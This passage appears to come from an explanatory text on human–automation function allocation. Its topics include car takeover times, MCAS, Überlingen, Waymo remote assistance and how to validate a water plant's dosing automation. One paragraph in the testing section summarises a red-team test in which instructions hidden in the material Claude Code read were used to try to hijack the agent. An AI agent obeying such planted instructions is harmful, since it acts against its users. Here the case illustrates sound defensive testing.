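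A failure at the first step is the worst because it prevents the later steps. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a simulator study in which the automation stopped without warning. Drivers who had been doing a visual task on a screen near the gear shift took longer to take over, and left their lane more often, than drivers who had only been watching the road and its signs. Their eyes moved erratically, apparently because they were searching the road and the dashboard for an explanation.

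A warning can also come too late to help. In tests of two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) found that when the cars drifted out of their lane, the takeover request came only about half a second beforehand.

How quickly a driver takes over from an automated car depends on what the driver was doing and how the car warns them. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds on average. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to sound or vibration than to a visual warning alone, though few studies made that comparison. They were also about a second faster the second time they took over, which supports giving them practice.

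Drivers can look up at the road faster than they can understand what is happening on it. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds, was the main predictor of whether drivers avoided a collision, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Carmakers cannot choose their customers by working memory, so the car has to give people who have less of it enough time to take over.

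### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times, mostly from simulators. The times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and people generally took longer when they had more time. Takeover time therefore depends on drivers' willingness to hurry as well as their ability to respond quickly, and a fast response may be panicked.

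Most experiments hurry the driver, but a handover at a planned motorway exit is unhurried. To study unhurried handovers, Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 people either watch the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and the readers took longer and their times varied more. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds (The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*), so these drivers always knew that another was close, and someone an hour into a film might well be slower.

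Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range of takeover times, rather than the mean or median. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), which timed the last steps of 540 takeovers separately, shows why. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button, and at most 5.55 seconds. They took another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the car, but up to 21.20 seconds.

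The slowest of the 540 drivers took about 21 seconds to take control. That fits a lognormal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side, whereas a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and spread would put the slowest driver at about 12 seconds. With the lognormal curve, roughly one takeover in nine would still be incomplete ten seconds after the request, although the average driver had control after seven.

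Rare delays matter because handovers are common. If 100,000 cars each ask their driver to take over once a day, a delay that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 handovers will happen 100 times a day. The pooled averages understate the problem because they leave out drivers who never responded.

### Working out the time budget

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation can no longer cope. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found suggested budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. They suggest that the car predict how long the individual driver will need and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the takeover averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds. They also warn against very long budgets, because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

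The time has to be converted into distance, since the car must know about the limit that far ahead.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in 1 second | 16.7 m | 36.1 m |
| Distance in 2.72 seconds (Zhang and colleagues' mean) | 45 m | 98 m |
| Distance in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance in 25.7 seconds (Eriksson and Stanton's slowest) | 428 m | 928 m |
| Distance to stop, braking at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |

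Suppose a car at 130 km/h can recognise a stopped lorry 200 metres ahead. It could stop by itself with 37 metres to spare. If it handed over control instead, a driver who needed 2.72 seconds to take over would have 102 metres left and could only just stop by braking very hard, at 7 m/s². A driver who needed four seconds would have 56 metres left and, even braking as hard, would hit the lorry at more than 80 km/h.

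The car must therefore handle sudden hazards itself. A handover can work only for limits that the car identifies well in advance, such as a motorway exit, mapped roadworks or the end of the approved road. To give ten seconds' notice at 130 km/h, the car must identify the limit 361 metres ahead, or 524 metres ahead if it also needs room to stop when nobody responds. The limit may be beyond the range of its sensors, so the car usually has to rely on maps, weather data or messages from other vehicles.

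### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the international standard for approving Level 3 lane-keeping systems, divides the work similarly. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023. The system may drive only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand. For a planned event, such as an exit, the car must make the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, it must make the demand when it detects the event. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, slowing down with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting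 the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

The driver must stay belted in the seat, and the car must check for signs that they are available, such as eye movements or use of the controls. A driver who falls asleep should therefore get a warning before the automated system reaches any limit.

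The original version required the car's sensors to cover only 46 metres ahead at 60 km/h, about a quarter of the distance the car travels in ten seconds. The car has to respond to anything that appears within that range. If the driver had to respond instead, the range would be dangerously short.

The car must therefore wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, and the regulation does not assume that everyone will be ready by then. Even so, Britain's transport department questioned whether ten seconds is enough, and stopping in a motorway lane reduces the risk but does not remove it. A driver who wakes up late may also take over during the manoeuvre, when the car is slower than the traffic behind it.

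### Which Level 3 cars are on sale

Few buyers can use any of this at the end of 2026. Countries must write the 130 km/h version into national law, and S&P Global named only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that had done so by April. Mercedes-Benz, like BMW, has dropped Level 3 for now. It launched its updated S-Class and EQS without its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, which had reached 95 km/h in Germany (Auto.cz, *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*). In the United States, Drive Pilot had been the only certified Level 3 system, and it worked only on some motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 miles an hour (Jacobs, *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*).

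Mercedes is working on a version for up to 130 km/h but has given no date. Hindustan Times' *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* reports that the company will skip Level 3, but Auto.cz quotes Mercedes' head of driver assistance as saying that the company has not given up on it.

China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, a Changan sedan for up to 50 km/h on certain expressways in Chongqing and an Arcfox sedan for up to 80 km/h on three routes in Beijing (UA.News' *Volkswagen receives China permit to test Level 3 system*). Changan expects mass production of Level 3 cars only in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026). Volkswagen is aiming for the second half of that year in China.

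### Giving the machine the last move

Some systems reverse the handover and take control from the person. Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014, works out the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot waits too long, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up. Inagaki describes an earlier design in which the computer first warned the pilot and did not intervene if the pilot responded strongly enough.

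The engineers' first priority was that the system do no harm, followed by staying out of the pilot's way and then preventing collisions. It therefore waits until nearly the last moment at which a recovery would work. By then, a pilot who was flying low on purpose would already have pulled up. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

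The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX could also move the aircraft's controls without the pilots asking it to. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like the older models. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

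In October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two crashes killed 346 people.

MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. The pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switch. A pilot who restored only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time would lose half a degree per cycle, or 5 degrees in ten cycles. On the Lion Air flight, the captain kept up with MCAS, then handed the controls to the first officer, who made shorter corrections.

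| | Ground-collision avoidance | MCAS as first sold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Aircraft's position and motion, checked against a terrain map | One of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the airflow |
| Notice to the pilot | Pilots know the system, and marks on the display close in before it acts | Pilots' manual did not describe it |
| Override | Pilot can hold a switch on the stick to stop it | Column switch interrupted it; two other switches shut off all electric trim |
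| Repetition | Stops when the aircraft is clear of the ground | Restarted while the reading stayed high |

Pilots of earlier 737s could stop the stabiliser from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the column. Boeing disabled that feature while MCAS was operating, so the most natural response no longer worked. The two cutout switches did work, and a Lion Air crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, had used them to save the aircraft the day before it crashed. The Ethiopian pilots used them too, but by then their aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the stabiliser.

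Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted movement within a few seconds. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off at the same time, as happened in both accidents. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, so Boeing had evidence that some responses would be slow but still designed for the average.

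The systems differ in other ways too. Fighter pilots have specialised training, and MCAS was meant to smooth ordinary handling, not prevent an imminent crash. But the changes US regulators required before the MAX flew again in 2020 dealt with the differences described above. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree by much, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column, and pilots now train for it.

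### A handover plan for the plant

Like MCAS, the plant's outlet valve can act again after the operator overrides it. The valve can safely act on the lower of its two readings when they disagree, whereas MCAS should have done nothing when its sensors disagreed, because moving the stabiliser was dangerous. When the operator cancels a closure, the cancellation should hold for half an hour, which is long enough to do a hand test. Otherwise the valve would try to close every minute on the same false reading, and the operator would have to keep cancelling throughout the storm.

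The switch to manual control also needs a plan. The pump should keep its current speed when the operator takes over, so that the dose does not jump to the last manual setting. The screen should show why the software is handing over, the dose it was using, and the chlorine trend over the past few hours.

A new dose takes time to show in the water, so the handover should count as complete only after two good hand tests half an hour apart. The plan should allow at least an hour for this. The software should therefore hand over control as soon as the dose reaches its maximum. If it waited for the alarm at 0.6, one wrong dose could use up most of the time left.

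## Checking that the assignments fit together

The water plant's outlet valve now acts on the lower of two analyser readings, an alarm sounds when the two differ, and a cancelled closure stays cancelled for half an hour. There is a good reason for each rule.

Suppose a technician takes one analyser to the bench for a two-hour cleaning, and its sensor reads zero in the open air. The alarm sounds, and the software announces that it will close the valve. The operator spends 15 minutes on a hand test, finds nothing wrong and cancels the closure. Half an hour later, the software announces it again. Over the two hours, the operator gets three notices and spends 45 minutes on hand tests. If the operator misses a notice, the town switches to its storage tanks for no reason.

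The technician can fix this by marking the analyser as out of service, so that the valve and the alarm use only the other one. Because this lets the technician switch off part of a safety system, the mark should apply to only one analyser at a time and expire after two hours.

### Requirements for a whole allocation

An allocation table has one row per function, so it doesn't show clashes between rows. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, reviewed the problems that arise in operation and derived five requirements for the whole allocation. They don't look for a single best allocation, because one that works in routine conditions may not work in difficult ones.

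| Requirement | How the plant could fail it |
|---|---|
| Each person or machine can perform each of its functions | Software chooses doses from a sensor lying on a bench |
| Each can perform all of its functions together | Operator has to test the water, look at the river and phone the manager in the same 15 minutes |
| The division needs only a reasonable amount of coordination | Operator cancels the same closure three times in a morning |
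| The allocation suits the pace of the work | Handover needs two hand tests half an hour apart, but the river changes every 20 minutes |
| Designers decide the allocation deliberately and early | Nobody is assigned to list the options |

Comparing people with machines one function at a time, as Fitts's list does, can satisfy only the top row. It can miss effects on workload, because taking a function away from someone may save them very little work if they still need the same information for another function. For example, an operator who no longer sets the pump's speed still has to know it to diagnose falling chlorine, and now has to look it up.

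Dividing work between people and automation means they have to coordinate. Feigh and Pritchett call this coordination teamwork, and some of it is hard to foresee. For example, a pilot may fly with the control column while the automation controls the engines. These look like separate functions on paper, but a change of thrust also tilts the nose, and the pilot has to correct it.

They want designers to settle all this before anyone builds the software and screens. After that, redesign may cost so much that the organisation tries to fix the allocation with procedures and training instead.

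### Eight measures and a simulated arrival

*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) proposes eight measures of an allocation as a whole. Designers can take these measurements from a computer model, a simulator session or real operations.

| Measure | What to count | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Actions, their duration, and moments with too many at once | Operator's minutes of work in the busiest half hour |
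| Coherence | Functions that belong wholly to one party | 5 of 9 |
| Mismatch of authority and responsibility | Functions that a machine performs and a person answers for | 5 of 9 |
| Interruptions | Times the automation breaks into a procedure | Alarms during a hand test |
| Limits of the automation | Time spent in conditions it cannot handle | Hours with the dose at its maximum |
| Stability of the person's work | Share of actions the person could not foresee | Unexpected closure notices |
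| Adaptation | Whether the design suits the way a person works under pressure | Whether a hurried operator can find the river data |
| Performance | Whether the whole system meets its goals | Hours outside the chlorine range |

Reading the sensor, diagnosing, listing options, approving high doses and verifying are each assigned to one party. The software performs five functions for which a person is accountable: reading, detecting, dosing within the range, moving the pump and closing the valve. Each of these five functions creates checking work for someone.

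Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*, a report to NASA on research from 2006 to 2010, applies the same eight measures to a computer model of a Boeing 747 descending into Los Angeles. The model includes the pilot as well as the aircraft, so no real pilots took part. It compares four allocations:

- Highly automated: the automation flies the programmed route and receives the air traffic controllers' instructions directly.
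- Mostly automated: the same, except that the pilot receives the instructions and programs them in.
- Mixed: the automation follows the route over the ground, and the pilot manages height and speed.
- Mostly manual: the pilot sets targets for heading, height and speed, and the autopilot holds them.

The 360 simulated flights included normal arrivals, late permission to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. They also varied in how far ahead the pilot looked and how many tasks the pilot could do at once. The action counts and the last row below come from flights with practically no limit on simultaneous tasks.

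| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's actions per flight | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Functions belonging wholly to one party, of 21 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 16 |
| Mismatches of authority and responsibility | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interrupted procedures per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Seconds needing a steeper descent than the limit | 172 | 177 | 109 | 74 |

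The mixed allocation gave the pilot the most to do, because the pilot had to operate the autopilot's controls, as in the mostly manual allocation, and also monitor the automation, as in the automated ones. The highly automated and mostly manual allocations did not differ significantly in the number of actions or their total duration, but monitoring made up much more of the pilot's work in the highly automated one.

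When the model limited the pilot to three tasks at once, most of the tasks the pilot dropped were monitoring tasks, because the researchers had given those the lowest priority. The allocations with the most mismatches therefore depended most on the tasks a busy pilot drops.

None of the four allocations was best in every situation. When permission to descend came late, the two more automated allocations broke more height restrictions, because the flight computer had a programmed limit on its rate of descent and the modelled pilot did not notice it. They did better in the tailwind, because the computer adjusted its targets constantly and the pilot did so only at intervals.

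The pilot in the model follows rules that the researchers wrote, so the results can't predict how real pilots would behave. But they show that the measures can distinguish between allocations that look equally reasonable on paper. Coherence is the weakest measure, because the score depends on how the modeller breaks up the work, and the difference between 14 and 16 functions is small. The mismatch counts assume that a certified autopilot can be responsible for heading, speed and rate of descent. Feigh and Pritchett hold that nobody can delegate responsibility to automation. If they are right, all four counts rise by three, but their order stays the same.

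### Interdependence analysis

The eight measures can show that a division works badly, but a designer also needs to know what to change. Coactive design, which starts from how people and machines depend on each other, includes a table for this called interdependence analysis. For each function, the designer asks who can do it, how reliably, and who else could help. Help may be essential, as when a load is too heavy for one robot, or optional, as when a person confirms a robot's identification of an object. The designer chooses which kinds of help to support, then works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct for that help to work.

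| Function | Who can do it | Who can help | What each must observe | What each must predict | What each must direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose falling chlorine | Operator, though not always correctly | Software, with a list of known causes; technician, with news of the analysers | Operator: chlorine trend, pump speed, filters, river. Software: which analysers are in service | Operator: that the pump will hold its speed meanwhile | Operator can tell the software to ignore an analyser |
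| Close the outlet valve | Software, if its readings are right; operator, by hand | Operator, with a hand test | Operator: both readings, time left, tank levels. Software: result of the hand test | Operator: when the valve will close and when it will reopen | Operator can cancel, or close the valve at once |

In the row for the valve, nobody is assigned to reopen it or to watch the storage tanks while it is closed, although the tanks hold only a few hours of water. The plant could have the operator reopen the valve after two good hand tests half an hour apart, and have the software call the manager when the tanks have two hours of water left.

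Matthew Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 robotics competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script, but the robot repeatedly failed when replaying it. The robot could not check its own grasp, and the script had removed the operator's chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each movement in advance. Any failure still meant starting again, so they also let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

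In the competition's five hose runs, the operator used 50 scripts. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from all eight. It finished first, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. The win is weak evidence for the method, since the team that invented it may also have had better engineers or a better walking robot. The failed script is better evidence, because the team changed what the operator could see and direct while the robot and the task stayed the same.

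### Two opposite instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

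The Boeing's crew followed their system, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction. Both aircraft descended, and they collided 36 seconds after the systems gave their instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

Each assignment made sense by itself. Controllers keep aircraft apart, the collision-avoidance system is there in case they fail, and the crew flies the aircraft. But the controller could not see the system's instructions to the crews, and the system worked without using the controller's instructions. Only the Tupolev's crew received both sets of instructions, and they had seconds to choose between them. Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the rules for the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller's instructions more weight than the system's.

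The same conflict had arisen seventeen months earlier over Japan, when an airliner's crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of the one from their collision-avoidance system and narrowly missed another aircraft.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made explicit that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance system at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following the system, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

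The rule works because everybody knows the ranking in advance and the two systems coordinate directly. It covers only one kind of emergency manoeuvre. A general rule that the machine takes precedence would have been disastrous with MCAS, which acted on data from a single faulty sensor.

A similar conflict can arise over the plant's valve if the software announces a closure while the manager, worried about low tanks, phones the operator to keep the valve open. The plant can settle this beforehand by ruling that, regardless of who phones, the closure goes ahead unless a hand test shows enough chlorine.

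### Responsibility without control

Ranking instructions settles who prevails, but the person answerable for the result may still have had no real influence on it. Debates about autonomous weapons produced a name for what that person lacks, "meaningful human control". According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later gave it two conditions:

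- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the reasons of the relevant people.
- Tracing: it is possible to trace responsibility for that behaviour to at least one person.

The conditions for meaningful human control are adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly, so an engineer who sets good limits may have more meaningful control than an operator who approves every action without reading it.

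The plant's software normally meets the tracking condition, because it doses to meet the managers' target in line with their reasons for setting it. It fails the condition when it doses the town's water using readings from a sensor lying on a bench, because that serves nobody's reasons. Doses within the agreed range fail the tracing condition, because the allocation table did not show whether the operator or the manager was answerable for them. The manager sets the range and can judge its risks, so the manager should answer for doses inside it. The operator should answer for the hand tests and for what they do about the results.

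These judgements are hard to verify from a table. Liu and Xu report that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised the term as subjective. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, looked for evidence in how people drive. They put 24 drivers in a simulator, with a virtual reality headset and a motorised steering wheel, to overtake slower traffic on a two-lane road. In the automated runs, the car held its speed and helped to steer, but each time it failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning, so the driver had to step in.

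Each driver did four runs with shared control and four with traded control. In traded control, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, and it resumed about a second after the driver let go. After each run, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, responsible, and understood by the car.

Shared control was safer by the behavioural measures. Drivers reacted sooner to the failure, had a larger time margin to avoid hitting the motorcyclist, and needed less force. The researchers found only one of the 15 links they had predicted between drivers' behaviour and their ratings of how they felt. The more the driver and the motor pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Contrary to prediction, drivers who reacted later felt more in control.

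With 15 tests, one or two may look significant by chance. The link between conflict and feeling understood remains significant after a strict correction for this (0.001 × 15 = 0.015), but the link between slow reactions and feeling in control does not (0.014 × 15 = 0.21). George and colleagues treat all these results as preliminary because the drivers were 24 young people from one university.

Drivers felt understood when the car's path happened to match what they wanted, although the car was following a recorded path and could not understand anybody. A designer who asks operators whether they feel in control may therefore be measuring how smoothly the automation runs. The researchers measured feelings of control and responsibility, so the experiment does not establish whether either mode satisfies the two conditions. To establish that, the designer still has to check what the person could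 have known and changed in the time available.

### How many systems one person can supervise

An allocation that suits one person and one machine may fail when the same person gets ten machines. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich published a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can manage. It uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to deal with it.

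number of systems = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, its cycle takes 10 minutes, so one person can attend to ten robots in turn (9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10).

That schedule works only if the robots need help one after another, exactly a minute apart. If two need help at once, one waits. Cummings and colleagues therefore added waiting time to the interaction time. Waiting time includes any delay before the operator notices that a robot needs help. With one minute of waiting per request, the number of robots becomes 9 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1, or 5.5. The operator is then busy only half the time, since each of the 5.5 robots needs one minute of help in every 11.

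The wait depends on the number of systems, so a designer has to estimate it before using the formula, and standard queueing theory can help. If both times vary at random around their averages, each request waits about two minutes when one person handles ten robots, and about half a minute when one person handles five. Whether a two-minute wait matters depends on what the robot does in the meantime.

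Waymo's driverless taxis, which get help from remote staff, are a large real-world example. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent.

By the formula without waiting, 43 vehicles per person means each car needs at most one minute of help for every 42 minutes it runs alone. The real ratio differs because some cars are parked and some of the 70 people deal with crashes. With 70 people on duty around the clock, there are 705,600 minutes of staff time a week, so rides get less than 1.8 minutes of help on average, even if staff are never idle. Waymo does not say there how often its cars request help, so the actual amount could be far lower.

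The agents can cover so many cars because they only advise the cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that responds to crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, similarly told Senator Markey's office that its specialists supply human context when a truck requests it and do not operate the truck.

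Remote advice can conflict with what the car detects, which raises the same question as the Überlingen collision about which should prevail. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven operators of driverless vehicles, and all said their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office thinks a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim. It also found that the companies had set their own limits on the delay between car and adviser, which affects whether the advice still suits road conditions when it arrives.

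The formula also assumes that the systems need help at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dead traffic lights, and the company said afterwards that a surge of requests for confirmation had caused delays. Enough staff for an average hour may be too few when one event affects the whole fleet.

The water company would face the same problem if it put one operator in charge of several plants on the same river. On a dry night, each plant needs a five-minute check every hour, so the formula gives 55 ÷ 5 + 1, or 12 plants. In a storm, every plant reaches its maximum dose at about the same time. Diagnosing the cause, listing the options, choosing a dose and setting the pump take 65 minutes per plant, and the operator has three and a half hours before it is too late for a remedy. That is enough for three plants at most, with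 15 minutes to spare and no time for hand tests or travel between plants.

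## Testing the allocation and changing it in service

The limit of three plants per operator depends on estimates, such as 40 minutes to diagnose falling chlorine, a task nobody has timed. A test before use replaces these estimates with measurements. Measurements will need to continue afterwards, because the river, the software and the operators' skills will all change.

### Planning the test

*Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) gave the NRC a method for evaluating a whole control room together with the people who run it. Such a test needs real operators, both new and experienced, in the crews that will work together, not students or the software's designers.

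The plant can't send badly dosed water to the town, so the testers connect the control screen to a computer model of the river, the pump and the contact tank.

| Scenario | What the testers do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dry night | Nothing | Routine dosing and boredom |
| Storm | Raise the river's demand for chlorine until the dose reaches its maximum | A process failure while the software works as designed |
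| Frozen software | Stop the readings and hold the last dose | A complete failure of the automation |
| Drifting analysers | Make both read 0.2 too high | A partial failure, with a screen that looks normal |

The last row matters because automation often fails partially. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed research for the NRC in *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*. They suspect that partial failures are harder to notice than complete ones, but found no tests of partial failures in the studies they reviewed.

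Testers should tell operators that something may go wrong, but not what or when. Most sessions should contain no failure, and a failure should not come in the first few minutes, when operators are still alert. After the first failure, an operator will be looking for another, so the response to the first is the best evidence of what would happen in service.

The test also needs a fair comparison. O'Hara and Higgins point out that several experiments compared automation that adapts to its user only with manual work, so any gain might have come from automating the work rather than from the adaptation. Similarly, to find out whether the weekly hour of manual dosing helps, the plant has to compare operators who do it with operators who don't, all using the same software.

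### What to measure

Detection covers the share of failures that operators notice and how long they take to notice them. Recovery time should run from the failure until the water is back in range, because an operator can respond within a minute but choose the wrong dose. Averages leave out people who never respond, as they do with takeover times for cars, so the testers should report those cases separately, along with the slowest times.

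A crew can also get a good result with no capacity to spare, so testers need to measure workload. The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they did. They then go through the 15 possible pairs and pick the one in each that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, and the score is

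workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose that after the storm an operator gives these ratings, with the weights in brackets: mental demand 80 (5), time pressure 70 (4), effort 60 (3), performance 40 (2), frustration 50 (1) and physical demand 10 (0). The weighted ratings add up to 990, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 66.

Two people may rate the same workload 66 and 45, so it is safer to compare the same operator's scores under two arrangements. There is no agreed score above which workload is too high. A single rating for a twelve-hour shift can hide a very busy quarter of an hour, and an operator who never noticed that the software had frozen will truthfully report an easy shift.

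Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure situation awareness. The testers freeze the simulator at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask questions whose answers can be checked against the simulator's records. At the plant, they might ask for the current chlorine reading, whether the dose is at its maximum, and when the chlorine will reach 0.4 if nobody acts. These questions cover the current state, what it means and what will happen next. The score is the share of correct answers.

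SAGAT tests memory, though it avoids asking people how aware they feel. An operator who can't recall the pump's speed but could find it on the screen in two seconds gets no credit. Operators also learn from the questions what to watch, so their scores may rise in later freezes. Nobody can freeze a working plant to ask the questions. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about measuring awareness in process control apply here, so a good SAGAT score should not outweigh a slow recovery.

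### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose operators notice every failure in the test. Their true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good once *n* reaches about 30.

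| Tests with no misses | Exact upper bound on the miss rate | Simulator time at four hours a test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 32 hours |
| 24 | 12% | 96 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 240 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,200 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12,000 hours |

Sixty tests without a miss therefore support only the claim that the miss rate is below 5%. One miss in 60 raises the bound to nearly 8%, and the plant would then need 93 tests in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 5%.

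The tests also have to be independent. If the plant has eight operators, it can run only eight first-surprise tests, one per operator. Even if all eight catch the failure, the true miss rate could be as high as 31%. Repeated tests on the same operators provide less evidence than as many tests on different operators, because someone who always overlooks a frozen reading will give the same result each time.

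In a security test that Anthropic commissioned for Claude Code, testers tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models with the automatic check running. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4%. But they were 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the evidence is closer to 72 tests, and the bound is about 4%. The same scenarios succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against an OpenAI model with a similar check, so they weren't too easy to resist. The bound still covers only attacks like these, which the attackers had tuned against an older Anthropic model.

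Two safeguards together can achieve very low miss rates that one operator cannot. Showing that a single safeguard misses fewer than 0.25% of failures takes about 1,200 tests without a miss. Two safeguards need only 60 such tests each, because 60 tests show a miss rate below about 5%, and 5% of 5% is 0.25%. This calculation assumes that their misses are independent. The operator and the outlet valve both rely on the analysers, so their misses are independent only if the operator also tests the water by hand.

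### Changing the allocation during operation

An allocation that passes its tests can still work better at some times than at others. In adaptive automation, the machine triggers changes in who does what, while in adaptable automation a person does. The plant's dosing is adaptable because a person can switch it to manual. It would also be adaptive if the software handed over control automatically whenever the dose reached its maximum.

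An adaptive system needs a trigger for changing the allocation. Inagaki sorts triggers into critical events, measurements of the person, and models that predict the person's state. The table divides the measurements into two types.

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Dose reaches its maximum | Needs no sensors on the operator | Ignores how busy this operator is |
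| Performance | Operator misses several faults | Reflects the person at work | Performance has to fall first |
| Measured state | Heart rate, pupil size, brain activity | May give warning before performance falls | Changes fast, and movement and emotion affect it |
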